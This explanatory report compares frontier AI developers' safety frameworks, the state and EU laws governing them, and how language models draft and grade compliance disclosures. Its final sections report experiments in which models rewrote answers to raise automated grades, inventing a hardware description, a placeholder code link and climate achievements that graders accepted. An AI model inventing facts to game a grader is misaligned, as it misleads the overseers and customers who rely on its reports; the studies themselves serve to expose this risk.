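For each commitment in a framework, an overseer can ask who must do what, when, on what trigger, and how an outsider would know if the developer broke it.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes a vague clause from version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, under which safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe.

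METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) includes a much firmer clause from xAI. The company will deploy a system only if it answers fewer than one in 20 "restricted queries". xAI measures this with biology and chemistry questions that it developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.

| Question | Google DeepMind's clause | xAI's clause |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | Nobody in particular | xAI |
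| What must they do? | Possibly update the safety case | Keep the answer rate below 1 in 20 |
| When? | No deadline | When it deploys a system |
| On what trigger? | Someone decides that an update is necessary | Any deployment |
| How would an outsider know of a breach? | There is nothing to breach | A published or leaked score of 1 in 20 or more |

Google DeepMind could go years without updating a safety case and still keep its promise, whereas xAI would break its own rule if it deployed a model that answered 8% of the restricted questions. But xAI keeps the test internal, so outsiders depend on the company to publish the score. xAI also says on the framework's first page that it "may utilize" its thresholds, so it could argue that even this number is optional.

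A precise limit can also be lax. If a model answers 4% of restricted questions, which is within xAI's limit, and each attempt is independent, someone who asks 20 times has a 56% chance (1 − 0.96²⁰) of getting at least one answer. Real refusals are probably less random than that, but xAI's clause doesn't specify a number of attempts. The company's limit on dishonesty is looser still. It requires a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie.

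The questions therefore help a reader judge whether anyone could hold a company to a clause, but not whether the clause would keep people safe.

### SaferAI's assessment

In a study for SaferAI, a French non-profit, Stelling and colleagues graded the safety frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework on every criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100%, and supported each score with quotations and reasons. They gave more weight to the criteria they considered more important.

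Anthropic scored highest (34%), followed by OpenAI (33%), the Emirati company G42 (24%), Meta (21%), Google DeepMind (20%), Microsoft and Amazon (18% each), xAI and NVIDIA (16% each), Magic (11%), Naver (10%) and Cohere (8%). The median was 18%.

These scores are low partly because the standard is high. Stelling and colleagues call it aspirational, since nuclear engineers have had decades to develop practices that AI developers are only starting to work out. A fairer comparison is with what other AI developers have already written down. The researchers took the best score any company achieved on each criterion and found that a company adopting the practices behind all of these scores would score 54%, three times the median.

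That figure is probably a little too high. The highest of 12 scores is more likely than the others to include a grader's error in the company's favour, and the calculation uses the highest score 65 times. It also assumes that practices from a dozen companies would work together in one company. Even so, companies could clearly improve their frameworks a lot by copying each other.

| Area | Median | Best practices combined | A common gap |
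|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% | No company commits to a process for finding entirely new kinds of risk |
| Analysing risks | 17% | 39% | No company states what probability of severe harm it would accept |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% | No company promises not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings |
| Governing risks | 20% | 75% | Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit |

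The difference between governance and analysis helps an overseer interpret vague answers. Banks have long had risk committees and internal auditors, so a developer that is vague about who makes decisions has plenty of examples to copy. But a developer may be vague about the probability of an AI-assisted pandemic because nobody yet knows how to estimate it.

#### Discretionary language

Most of the frameworks use discretionary language for the most important decisions, such as pausing development. xAI, for example, writes that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable", without defining either word. OpenAI makes a firmer promise to halt development at its highest capability level until it has adequate safeguards, but also makes its leadership responsible for all final decisions, "including accepting residual risks". Four companies,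 including these two, shared the highest score on pausing, which was only 50%.

A company can also keep discretion less obviously, by tying its safeguards to what competitors do. In the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that SaferAI assessed, Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor developed similar capabilities without equivalent protection. It said it would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to act. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat. Clauses like these allow a company's standard to fall without any change to the text of its framework, so comparing versions will not reveal the drop.

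Companies have a reasonable argument for such clauses. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out that fixed thresholds could put a careful developer at a disadvantage if its competitors continue to use weaker safeguards. A company that makes this argument can still commit to announcing when it has used the exception, which would at least let outsiders see that the standard has changed.

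Stelling and colleagues deliberately scored "may consider" lower than "will". The low scores therefore partly measure discretionary language, so citing them as separate evidence that such language goes with poor risk management would be circular.

#### What the scores leave out

The assessment covers only written commitments, so a company that ignored its own impressive framework would score well, and a company with excellent safeguards would score badly if its framework was short. xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card even though it had committed to sharing evaluation results, and the commitment was specific enough for outsiders to see that xAI had broken it.

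The scores also don't show whether a practice is any good. A company can earn credit for defining a threshold that is far too high, or for hiring an auditor who knows little about AI. The grading required judgement, although two more researchers reviewed every score and SaferAI published its reasons. G42 ranked third, but SaferAI had helped write its framework, which is a possible conflict of interest. The researchers took their criteria from an earlier proposal that several of them had co-written.

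Other rankings differ because they assess different things. AI Lab Watch, a website that grades developers, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead. Meta had made more explicit written commitments on modelling threats and monitoring deployed models, but AI Lab Watch also considered evidence from outside the frameworks.

### Revisions that weakened commitments

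xAI and Google DeepMind both revised their frameworks during SaferAI's study. In each case, some of the edits removed an answer to one of the questions about who, what, when and on what trigger.

| Company and subject | Earlier version | Later version | What readers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, outside testing | Committed to outside red-teaming of its safeguards | "May" give outside red teams unredacted copies of its publications | What xAI must do |
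| xAI, law enforcement | Would notify the authorities immediately | "May notify" them | Whether and when xAI must act |
| Google DeepMind, faster AI research | Progress accelerates substantially, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | Progress accelerates substantially "from historical rates" | The trigger |
| Google DeepMind, oversight | Named three internal councils | "Appropriate governance function" | Who is responsible |

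Google DeepMind also stopped listing the evidence it would use to monitor models after release, such as attempts at misuse and updated threat models. It now refers only to "post-market monitoring". This is a clear example of hollowing out, because the document still mentions the topic but no longer gives the details.

However, these two cases don't establish an industry trend, and weaker text doesn't prove that a company's practice is weaker. Google DeepMind may have dropped the names of its councils because it was reorganising them, and it may have removed the doubling from its research threshold because its staff no longer thought it was the right number. The new framework is also broader in some respects than other companies' frameworks. Of the 12 companies, only Google DeepMind covers all four of the risk areas SaferAI looked for, including harmful manipulation.

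The main objection is that neither company clearly justified its changes. Anthropic made a more drastic change in February 2026, when version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the promise to pause unilaterally, but it published extensive reasons that critics could respond to. An overseer comparing two versions of a framework should therefore list every "will" that has become "may" and every name or number that has been removed, and ask the company to explain each change.

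### Have the frameworks converged?

METR compared the same 12 companies' frameworks in December 2025 and recorded which of nine common elements each contained.

| Element | Frameworks that contain it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Accountability | 12 |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
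| Timing or frequency of evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Testing for a model's full capabilities | 7 |

The frameworks have converged on similar headings, but they also have a common origin. METR proposed such policies in 2023, and the following year 16 companies promised at the Seoul summit to publish one. Companies that work from the same outline will produce similar documents whether or not their practices are maturing.

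The content under each heading varies much more. Every framework has something on accountability, yet SaferAI's scores for governance ranged from 7% for Cohere to 49% for Anthropic. Only Anthropic described in any detail an executive in charge of risk. METR checked whether an element was present, so a sentence about "appropriate" oversight could count as much as a page on who can overrule whom.

Companies also set different thresholds, even for biological weapons, where most of them are worried about the same threat. The table compares the levels at which five developers would treat a model as dangerous or, in xAI's case, not deploy it.

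| Developer | Whom the model would help | Compared with what |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with basic technical backgrounds | No stated baseline |
| OpenAI | Novices with relevant basic training | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | Groups with low to medium resources | A world without generative AI |
| Amazon | People who are not experts in the subject | Other public research and tools |
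| xAI | Anyone who asks | No baseline, since xAI counts answers to restricted questions |

These differences could change a release decision. Suppose Larkmoor 4 would help a novice make a known pathogen, but a free competitor already gives the same help. Larkmoor 4 would cross OpenAI's threshold, because no such tool existed in 2021. It might not cross Amazon's, because the competitor is publicly available. It would pass xAI's measure if it could explain how to make the pathogen but almost always refused, whereas the other four developers would treat the underlying ability as a reason for stronger safeguards.

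The developers' vocabulary is more alike than their thresholds. Several use *uplift*, meaning the extra help a model gives someone compared with doing without it. Amazon writes of "material" uplift and Microsoft of "meaningful" uplift, while Anthropic's lower threshold is a model that can "significantly help". Standardising the noun is useful, but whether a model has crossed the threshold depends on the qualifier, which companies rarely define. Eight of the 12 companies in SaferAI's study scored 10% or less on quantitative thresholds.

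Companies' safety frameworks cover different risks. Meta's covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI adds AI that improves itself, and Google DeepMind adds manipulation and models that might undermine human control. Cohere concentrates on harms such as malware and discriminatory outputs, and argues that research on self-replicating AI is too immature to support a threat model. An overseer who asked all four companies "Do you assess severe risks?" would get a truthful yes from each, but the companies would be referring to different risks.

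### What the law now requires

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws for *frontier models*, which they define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. The strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

#### California

SB 53 requires these large developers to publish a framework covering ten topics, including risk thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of unreleased weights, and risks from the developer's own use of its models. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires the framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each topic. That verb is weak, because even "We involve third parties where appropriate" describes an approach to outside assessment. The statute specifies no minimum level of detail and lets each developer set its own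 thresholds.

The law is more specific about *transparency reports*, which a developer must publish when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must give seven basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and what else they did to follow their framework. Requiring results is a clear improvement on question 1c of the G7 form, where developers were not asked for any.

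SB 53 also addresses the unexplained revisions that SaferAI criticised. A large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The justification could be boilerplate ("to reflect evolving best practice"), but readers will at least know that the company considers the change material. If the developer redacts something, it must describe what it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret information, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

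#### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The act covers nearly the same topics as SB 53, but IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* quotes it as requiring a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. A company that writes only "as appropriate" will find it harder to argue that it has met that standard.

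New York has also created an office within its Department of Financial Services with the power to write detailed rules. California's law gives the agency responsible for it no such general power, according to the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The New York office could therefore specify what a risk threshold must contain without a new law.

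Illinois followed with its own law on 6 July 2026. Most of it takes effect at the start of 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and to hire an independent auditor every year begin on 1 January 2028 (DWT, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Neither of the other two states requires an audit. An auditor may struggle to reach a conclusion about a promise with no trigger or deadline, which could give developers covered by the law a reason to write firmer promises.

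The federal government could still challenge any of the three laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to contest state AI laws that they considered too burdensome. As of August 2026, it was unclear whether they would challenge these three, according to the accounting firm KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026).

#### The European Union

The EU AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers can demonstrate compliance by signing a voluntary Code of Practice. Signatories with the most capable models must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the Code's criteria.

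The EU Code of Practice has stricter requirements for thresholds than SB 53. METR quotes a measure that requires developers to define "measurable" tiers for each major risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. A developer therefore can't wait until a model is dangerous to decide what counts as dangerous. "Meaningful uplift" would meet this requirement only if the developer also explained how to measure it. The framework goes to the AI Office, however, so outside researchers may have to rely on a less detailed public version.

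The Code also includes a standard Model Documentation Form. It has fields for details such as a model's size, training data, computing power and energy use, and marks which information is for the AI Office, national regulators or companies that build on the model. Numeric fields are hard to fill with stock text. But developers provide much of this information to regulators only on request, and they do not have to publish the form.

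Developers must also publish a separate document, the training-data summary. In the AI Office's template, they name large public datasets and describe data they have licensed, collected from users or generated with AI. They must also list the internet domains from which they collected the most content, generally the top 10%. Developers that released a model before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish its summary.

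California's training-data law, AB 2013, took effect at the start of 2026 and applies to generative AI systems released since 2022. It requires a "high-level summary" of the training datasets covering 12 items, including their sources or owners, whether they include copyrighted or personal information, and when the developer collected them. Developers may give the number of data points as a general range.

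### Reading the filings

SB 53 allows developers to include a transparency report in a system card, so a document such as OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra can serve both purposes. That card, with its detailed results and its account of the steps that followed, goes well beyond the legal minimum. Larkmoor might try to meet the same requirement with much less:

> We assessed Larkmoor 4 for catastrophic risks under our framework and found them to be within acceptable limits. Outside evaluators contributed to the assessment.

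This statement mentions an assessment, a result and outside evaluators, but any developer could file it. A regulator could reasonably object that "within acceptable limits" is a conclusion, not a summary of results. The statute doesn't settle the point, so early decisions about what to accept will matter a great deal. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, lists the level of detail in frameworks among the design choices California still has to make.

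Anthropic's response to SB 53 shows why an overseer should check which document a developer has filed. In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for the law and kept its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. Stelling and colleagues graded the voluntary policy because they considered it more comprehensive. A reader who knew only that policy might therefore expect the legal filing to contain commitments that it lacks. The voluntary policy can also change separately, as it did in February.

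SaferAI and METR compared policies companies wrote before SB 53 took effect, so their findings provide a baseline but don't show whether filings under the law are better or worse. The table pairs clauses on the same statutory topic from those earlier policies.

| SB 53 topic | More specific | Less specific |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | OpenAI: a leap between model generations in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Google DeepMind: progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
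| Outside assessment | Anthropic: a third-party review of compliance about once a year | Meta: outside experts "where relevant" |
| Security of weights | Amazon: nearly three pages, including named encryption standards | xAI: "appropriate information security standards" |
| Governance | OpenAI: a named advisory group that reviews test results and recommends next steps | Google DeepMind: "appropriate governance function" |

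Every entry describes an approach, so a developer could argue that any of them satisfies SB 53. Readers of the filings can check whether the companies in the right column have moved to the left column. The specific clauses also have limits. Anthropic's annual review covered whether the company had followed its procedures, not whether they worked, and OpenAI's leaders could make decisions without the advisory group.

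After SB 53, a count like METR's will also be less informative. Large developers have to address the ten topics, so the number of frameworks with the right headings should rise even if no company changes its practices. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of nine laws and voluntary schemes, notes that the modest state bills that passed mirror what the industry was already doing, while more demanding ones failed.

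Training-data summaries call for a different test, because they report facts about the past. SaferAI and METR did not grade them, so a reader who wants to compare developers has to go through the answers item by item. The reader can start with someone who needs the information, such as a newspaper that wants to know whether Larkmoor trained on its articles. Under AB 2013, Larkmoor might write that it used "publicly available web data, some of which may be protected by copyright". Nearly every developer of a large language model could write that, so the newspaper would learn nothing. In the EU summary, the newspaper could look for its domain in Larkmoor's list. If the domain was there, the answer would be useful. If it was missing, Larkmoor might still have used a small number of the newspaper's articles, because the list covers only the largest sources.

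The same company may therefore be specific in Europe and vague in California, even if its view of secrecy hasn't changed. An overseer can use one filing to question the other. If Larkmoor has published a list of domains in Europe, it can hardly claim in California that their names are a trade secret.

### Does legal exposure make frameworks vaguer?

SB 53 may encourage the vagueness that makes frameworks hard to enforce. A large developer must comply with its own framework and faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, and precise promises are easier to violate. Larkmoor could be fined for testing a model in week five if it had promised to test in week four, but probably not if it had promised to test "at appropriate intervals".

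The ban on false statements also gives developers a reason to say little. They may not make materially false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk or about their compliance with their frameworks, though SB 53 excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that says less is less likely to need that exception. Anthropic wrote a less comprehensive document for the law, which fits this argument, but it is one case, and a company might also write a shorter document because the law covers fewer subjects.

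Stelling and colleagues reply that liability is part of the purpose. A framework does little for outsiders if the company cannot be held to it. This is a good answer to a developer that wants credit for a commitment without being liable for breaking it. But it doesn't solve the practical problem, because the developer can reduce its liability by choosing wording that commits it to less.

The size of the penalty and the timing of the changes both weaken the case that SB 53 is to blame. For the smallest company that counts as a large developer, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue, although penalties for multiple violations could add up and admitting a violation could help others sue. xAI weakened its framework in August 2025, before California's governor had signed the bill, and Google DeepMind revised its own in September, more than three months before the law took effect. Both companies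 could see legislation coming, but they could also have had commercial or technical reasons to want more freedom.

Lawmakers who accept the argument can set a minimum level of detail, as New York has begun to do with the words "in detail" and the EU with "measurable". A vague framework then carries a legal risk. But a detailed rule may become outdated. This is one reason *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the free-market think tank AEI, regards compulsory transparency as the right starting point for such a fast-changing technology. Rules about the form of a commitment should stay useful longer than rules about its content. A regulator can require every threshold to have a measure, a trigger and a named decision-maker without choosing the threshold's value.

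Developers can also be precise and keep some flexibility. Larkmoor might write:

> Before each release, outside testers will try to make the model write attack code for 50 software flaws that we have not used in training. If it succeeds on more than five, our head of security will delay the release. Our chief executive may overrule that decision but must publish the result and the reasons within 30 days.

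Larkmoor could still release a model that failed the test, so the clause does not tie the company to a threshold that may turn out to be wrong. But if the model succeeded on nine flaws and Larkmoor released it without explanation, the company would have broken a promise that any court could understand.

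## When language models write and grade the answers

A language model can now write a promise as precise as Larkmoor's in seconds, without a lawyer and whether or not anyone at the company intends to keep it. Slack-Jorgensen (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal in *AI Is Reshaping Financial Reporting and How Company Leadership is Catching Up*, reports that the chipmaker ON Semiconductor and the computer company Hewlett Packard Enterprise use AI to write first drafts of their quarterly and annual filings, which executives then edit. Automation has gone further with the security questionnaires that corporate customers send to software suppliers. In *Answering "Dumb Security Questionnaires"*, the security blogger ramimac (2024) complained that the only progress in five years had been to have language models write the questionnaires, answer them and assess the responses.

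### How a drafting tool works

Security questionnaires repeat each other so much that vendors such as Vanta and Conveyor sell software to answer them. The vendors' main selling point is time saved, but any figures they give are their own claims. The products differ, but a typical one works in four steps:

1. The company fills a store with its policies, audit reports and past answers.
2. When a question arrives, the tool searches the store for the passages closest to it in meaning.
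3. A language model writes a reply based on those passages.
4. An employee edits or approves the reply, which then joins the store.

Suppose a hospital asks Larkmoor, "Do outside specialists test each of your models before release?" Larkmoor's store contains a two-year-old policy, "Outside specialists will test every model before release", which the company adopted as a goal. It also contains the account of the six testers who worked on Larkmoor 3. Since then, Larkmoor has released a cheaper model, Larkmoor 4 Mini, which only its own staff tested. The tool writes:

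> Yes. Outside specialists test every Larkmoor model before release. For Larkmoor 3, six penetration testers spent four weeks trying to make the model write attack code.

The answer is false for Larkmoor 4 Mini, the model the hospital is buying, although nobody at Larkmoor set out to lie. The search found passages on the right subject but didn't check their age or whether they described a goal. The language model then changed "will test" to "test" to match the tense of the question. The employee who approved the reply saw a policy and a real example that seemed to support it. The approved reply matches the next customer's question better than the original policy does, so the tool will probably retrieve the reply, which lacks the "will" that might have alerted someone to the mistake.

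A tool can reduce this risk by showing the reviewer each source passage and its date. The reviewer still has to know about Larkmoor 4 Mini or ask someone who does, which takes up some of the time the tool was supposed to save. Signing off without asking is risky for the company too. Chiu (2025) warns of legal and regulatory risks for companies that use generative AI to write mandatory reports (*Using generative artificial intelligence in corporate narrative reporting*).

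Even an accurate store of past answers may contain little useful information. ramimac advises companies to answer in good faith but to make each answer only as specific as the question. If a customer asks whether a supplier has deadlines for fixing serious flaws, "Yes, we have a policy for that" may be enough, and the supplier need not give the deadlines. He expects the vendors of automated tools to follow the same advice. A tool that draws on years of such answers will produce more like them, however good its language model is.

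### How much disclosure is machine-written

The best large-scale estimates of language model use are for press releases and similar public text. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimated the share of sentences that a language model had written or substantially changed. Weixin Liang also led the 2024 study of 32,000 model cards.

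The method compares how often words occur in human-written and machine-written text. Suppose a word appears in 1% of the sentences people wrote before ChatGPT and in 5% of sentences from a language model. If it appears in 2% of new sentences, the best guess is that a quarter of them are machine-written, because three-quarters of 1% plus a quarter of 5% is 2%. The real calculation combines the frequencies of many words.

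| Text | Estimated machine-written share | Date of estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Company press releases on Newswire | 23.8% | September 2024 |
| Consumers' complaints to the US financial protection bureau | 17.7% | August 2024 |
| Company press releases on PRNewswire | 16.5% | September 2024 |
| Press releases from United Nations country teams | 13.7% | Third quarter of 2024 |

The researchers measured the method's error on mixtures of human and machine-written text in known proportions. Their estimates for press releases were up to 3.3 percentage points too high. When the true share in a Newswire sample was 22.5%, the method estimated 25.0%. On that evidence, the 23.8% in the table corresponds to a true share of about 21%. But the method misses machine-written text that people have edited heavily or that reads convincingly like human writing, so the researchers suggest treating their results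 as a lower bound. Growth levelled off from late 2023, possibly because most companies willing to use the tools had already started or because newer models were harder to detect.

None of these texts is an answer to an oversight questionnaire. Companies' formal disclosures to investors probably contained much less machine-written text in 2024, under 5% of new text, though the share has probably risen since. In an informal poll at an event for finance executives, reported by Controllers Council, 57% of respondents said they did not use generative AI for external reporting, so a large minority did.

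An estimate for thousands of documents also can't show who wrote a particular one. Fortune (2026) reports that Barron's, a financial newspaper, searched large American companies' documents for a sentence pattern associated with chatbots. It found the pattern in 49 documents in 2023, 100 in 2024 and 208 in 2025. The brokerage Schwab had used the pattern, but told Barron's that a person wrote its sentence. Chatbots learned the pattern from people, who still use it. An overseer who accused a developer of using AI because of its writing style could easily be wrong. Even a developer that did use AI may have used it to write up a test that it really ran.

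### Do readers learn less?

Two studies of American companies reached nearly opposite conclusions about whether machine-written disclosures are less informative.

Esade's *When AI writes risk*, a summary by one of the researchers, covers more than five million sentences from companies' risk sections between 2019 and 2024. AI-generated sentences rose by 38% after the launch of ChatGPT, a relative increase that could mean, for example, a change from 5% of sentences to 6.9%. Sections with more AI text were shorter and easier to read, but also more standardised, more repetitive from year to year and less specific to the company. Share prices and trading volumes reacted less to these sections.

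*More Than Human*, a study of earnings calls, instead links AI-generated language to larger share-price reactions to results and smaller errors in analysts' forecasts. The benefits were greater when the chief executive normally spoke unclearly. Managers with stronger reasons to mislead the market used less AI text.

The two findings may both be right, because they concern different documents. A language model can help a company explain the new figures in a results announcement, but it can also fill a risk section even when the company has no new risks to describe or prefers not to describe them. Questions about AI safety testing are more like risk sections, unless they ask for results. The Esade finding could also partly reflect which companies use AI, since those with few risks to report may be more willing to let a language model write the section.

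Irons's *The Influence of AI-Like Text on Responses To Disclosure* found a significant increase in AI-like text in the prepared remarks at the start of earnings calls after GPT-4's release, but none in managers' replies to questions. An overseer who suspects that a language model wrote a developer's answer could therefore learn something by calling the person who ran the test.

### Generated model cards

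Model cards are a good candidate for automation. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *MetaGAI* that sites such as Hugging Face host more than two million models and datasets, many from developers who lack the staff to document them properly. Nearly all of the 500 models that Chae and colleagues studied had a card, but those were the most popular models. Users of an obscure model with no card could at least learn from an imperfect draft what the model is for and what data it was trained on.

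In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) present MCGENIE, a tool that writes a model card from a model's files and research papers. They tested it on 48 Hugging Face models that already had good cards. The generated and original cards had an average similarity of about 0.9, where 1 means the same meaning.

That figure is misleadingly high because most of the sections with the highest similarity were empty or nearly empty in both versions. Similarity was lower, at 0.76 to 0.80, for sections that required judgement, such as caveats and recommendations. MCGENIE also left the caveats section empty in 12 cards and the recommendations section empty in 11, compared with three of the originals in each case. Those are probably the sections a hospital would most need when deciding whether to use a model.

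The accuracy test was more useful. Two language models compared each section with the files it cited, and a third settled disagreements. They found no errors in 26 of the 48 cards (54%). The other 22 had one to three incorrect sections out of 34. About 60% of the errors were mismatches with the cited source, such as the wrong dataset size, and 23% were claims that the sources did not support. The researchers did not confirm by hand that each flagged error was real, and a card could pass while leaving out something important.

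One error closely resembles Larkmoor's. The card for OpenAI's speech-recognition model Whisper large-v3 gave the number of audio channels as 80, citing the associated paper, but the model's configuration file gives 128. The tool had copied the paper's figure accurately, so a reviewer who checked only the citation would have approved it.

Zhang and colleagues tested generated cards on a larger scale, using 2,541 sets of documents that each linked a paper, its code and its Hugging Face page. For the reference cards, one model found relevant passages, three wrote separate drafts, and another checked the drafts against the sources and merged them. Two human experts rated a sample of the merged cards at about 4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.3 for unedited drafts. An extra checking step seems worthwhile, even when software does it.

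The three drafts, each written by a different model, also show one way boilerplate arises. They were especially similar in fields such as ethical considerations, mainly because the sources contained so little on the subject. If several developers used such tools to describe safety tests they had never documented, their answers would converge even if they had not copied each other and their practices had nothing in common.

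Zhang and colleagues then gave ten models only the paper and asked each for a complete card. The best model scored 4.55 out of 5 for quality on model cards but omitted 21% of the fields in the reference versions. The generated cards also used more hedging phrases where the reference cards gave concrete specifications. Adding the code and web pages to the model's input barely helped, so missing sources do not fully explain the missing fields. The researchers recommend treating generated cards as drafts for a person to check.

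These results probably overstate how well the tools work, because Toma and colleagues chose popular models with long cards, and Zhang and colleagues chose models with papers. MCGENIE depended heavily on papers, but a developer who has not written a card may well not have written a paper either. No tool can recover the results of a safety test that the developer never recorded.

### Raising a score without changing the work

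Developers can use software to improve their grades when overseers use software to grade answers. The clearest demonstration comes from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Authors who submit a paper must complete a checklist of 15 questions, such as whether the paper describes the computers used and whether the code is available. They answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and add a short justification. The checklist is a small questionnaire, and readers have the great advantage of being able to check its answers against the paper.

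*Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes a GPT-4-based assistant that authors could use for the 2024 conference. It read the paper and each answer, then either passed the answer or marked it as needing improvement. Authors made 234 submissions, and each received 8 to 13 requests for improvement. Of the 63 authors who completed surveys before and after using the assistant, about 70% said it was useful. But of the 52 survey responses that described problems, 20 complained of inaccuracy and 14 of excessive strictness. The assistant also wrote boilerplate itself, as generic advice was its most common kind of comment on every question.

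The researchers then tested whether an author could get higher scores without improving the paper. They gave the checklist answers to another model, GPT-4o, and told it to rewrite only the justifications. It revised them over three rounds, with the assistant's comments after each, and kept the best-scoring version of each answer. To reduce the effect of luck, the researchers graded the original and final versions three more times. Average scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions.

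Some of the rewriting may have been legitimate, since a clearer justification can deserve a better mark. But the researchers read the changes and found that GPT-4o had added a description of computer hardware that was not in the paper and made up a placeholder web address for the code. The assistant gave both answers full marks.

The assistant could not open links, which partly explains why it accepted the address. Accepting the hardware description is more worrying, because the assistant had the text of the paper and could have detected that the description was missing from it. Giving a grader evidence is not enough if it doesn't compare the answer with that evidence. Goldberg and colleagues do not report how many of the improved answers contained invented details, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from them. They had built the assistant to help authors, and ran this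 test to show the danger of using it as a reviewer.

In 40 cases, an author submitted the same paper twice. More than half of the justifications that authors changed for the second submission at least doubled in length, but only 13% of the changed justifications received a better mark. Among the answers that authors left unchanged, 7% received a better mark and 12% received a worse one. Changes to the paper may explain some of these differences in marks, but an overseer should still run an automated grader several times before relying on a mark near the boundary.

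A later experiment used real answers to a questionnaire from CDP, formerly the Carbon Disclosure Project, which asks companies about their climate targets and publishes an "A-List" of leaders. In *Judging It, Washing It*, Chuang, Chuang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini grade European companies' answers from 2022, and its scores separated A-List companies from the others fairly well. They then had the same model rewrite 100 other companies' answers to sound greener, under different restrictions, and graded the results.

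| Version of the answer | Average score out of 5 | Average win rate against other answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.96 | 48.2% |
| Rewritten, keeping the facts and length | 3.20 | 50.8% |
| Rewritten, keeping the facts | 3.52 | 58.7% |
| Rewritten without restrictions | 3.59 | 61.8% |

Without restrictions, the model invented achievements. One company had written only that it aimed to cut its use of refrigeration gas by 25%. The new version added that the company had already cut it by 10%, which would have misled a reader comparing suppliers.

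However, the model achieved almost nine-tenths of the gain on the five-point scale when told not to invent facts, and more than half of that depended on being allowed to write a longer answer. It sometimes invented figures despite being told not to, so the middle rows of the table do not measure style alone. In several cases it replaced useful information with platitudes.

Many of the original scores were close together, so gains that look small can matter. On the five-point scale, rewriting that was supposed to keep the facts reduced the measured gap between these companies and the A-List by about four-fifths. When the grader compared pairs of answers instead, the gap shrank by only about half. An overseer who has to use an automated grader should probably have it compare pairs of answers rather than mark each one, although this takes many more comparisons.

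Some of the improvement was fair, because corrections to grammar and spelling were especially common for companies from countries where English is not the main language, and a grader should not have penalised them for their English.

Both experiments used models that are several generations old. Current models would probably be better both at noticing that a paper doesn't describe its hardware and at inventing a plausible description. The results therefore show that this kind of gaming is possible, but not how often it would work today.

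### How well models grade compliance

Regulators and companies have good reason to want automated graders. Assessing one AI system under the EU AI Act can take up to two and a half days and cost up to €7,500, according to estimates cited in *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026). To test whether language models could do the work, the researchers needed technical documentation with expert grades. Hardly any real documentation is public, so they had a small OpenAI model write 120 excerpts about invented systems for purposes such as credit scoring and exam supervision. They told it to make about a third of the systems comply with the relevant article of the Act and the rest break it.

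Three people with legal training read each excerpt and rated its compliance from 1 to 5. Ten language models did the same. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to the experts, scoring within one point of their median on 113 of the 120 excerpts. Its weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that treats near misses as partial agreement, was 0.86. OpenAI's o3 mini had the lowest, at 0.62. It scored 54% of excerpts higher than the experts did and only 2% lower.

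Leniency matters more to a regulator than the overall agreement score, because a lenient grader lets through the filings that most need attention. Telling another model, GPT-4o, to be harsh made it less lenient but reduced its agreement with the experts. The experts also sometimes disagreed with each other. For one credit-scoring system, two gave the highest mark and the third the lowest.

The best models can evidently apply the Act's requirements to a written description about as well as an overseer could hope. But each system in the benchmark existed only in its excerpt, so any safeguard the text mentioned counted as present. A real developer can describe a safeguard it doesn't have, and Gemini's good result is no evidence that Gemini would notice.

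The excerpts themselves may be the more troubling result. A cheap model wrote them as technical documentation for systems that nobody had built. The experts also rated how plausible each one was as a document that a large company in Europe might give its assessor, and the median rating was 4 out of 5.

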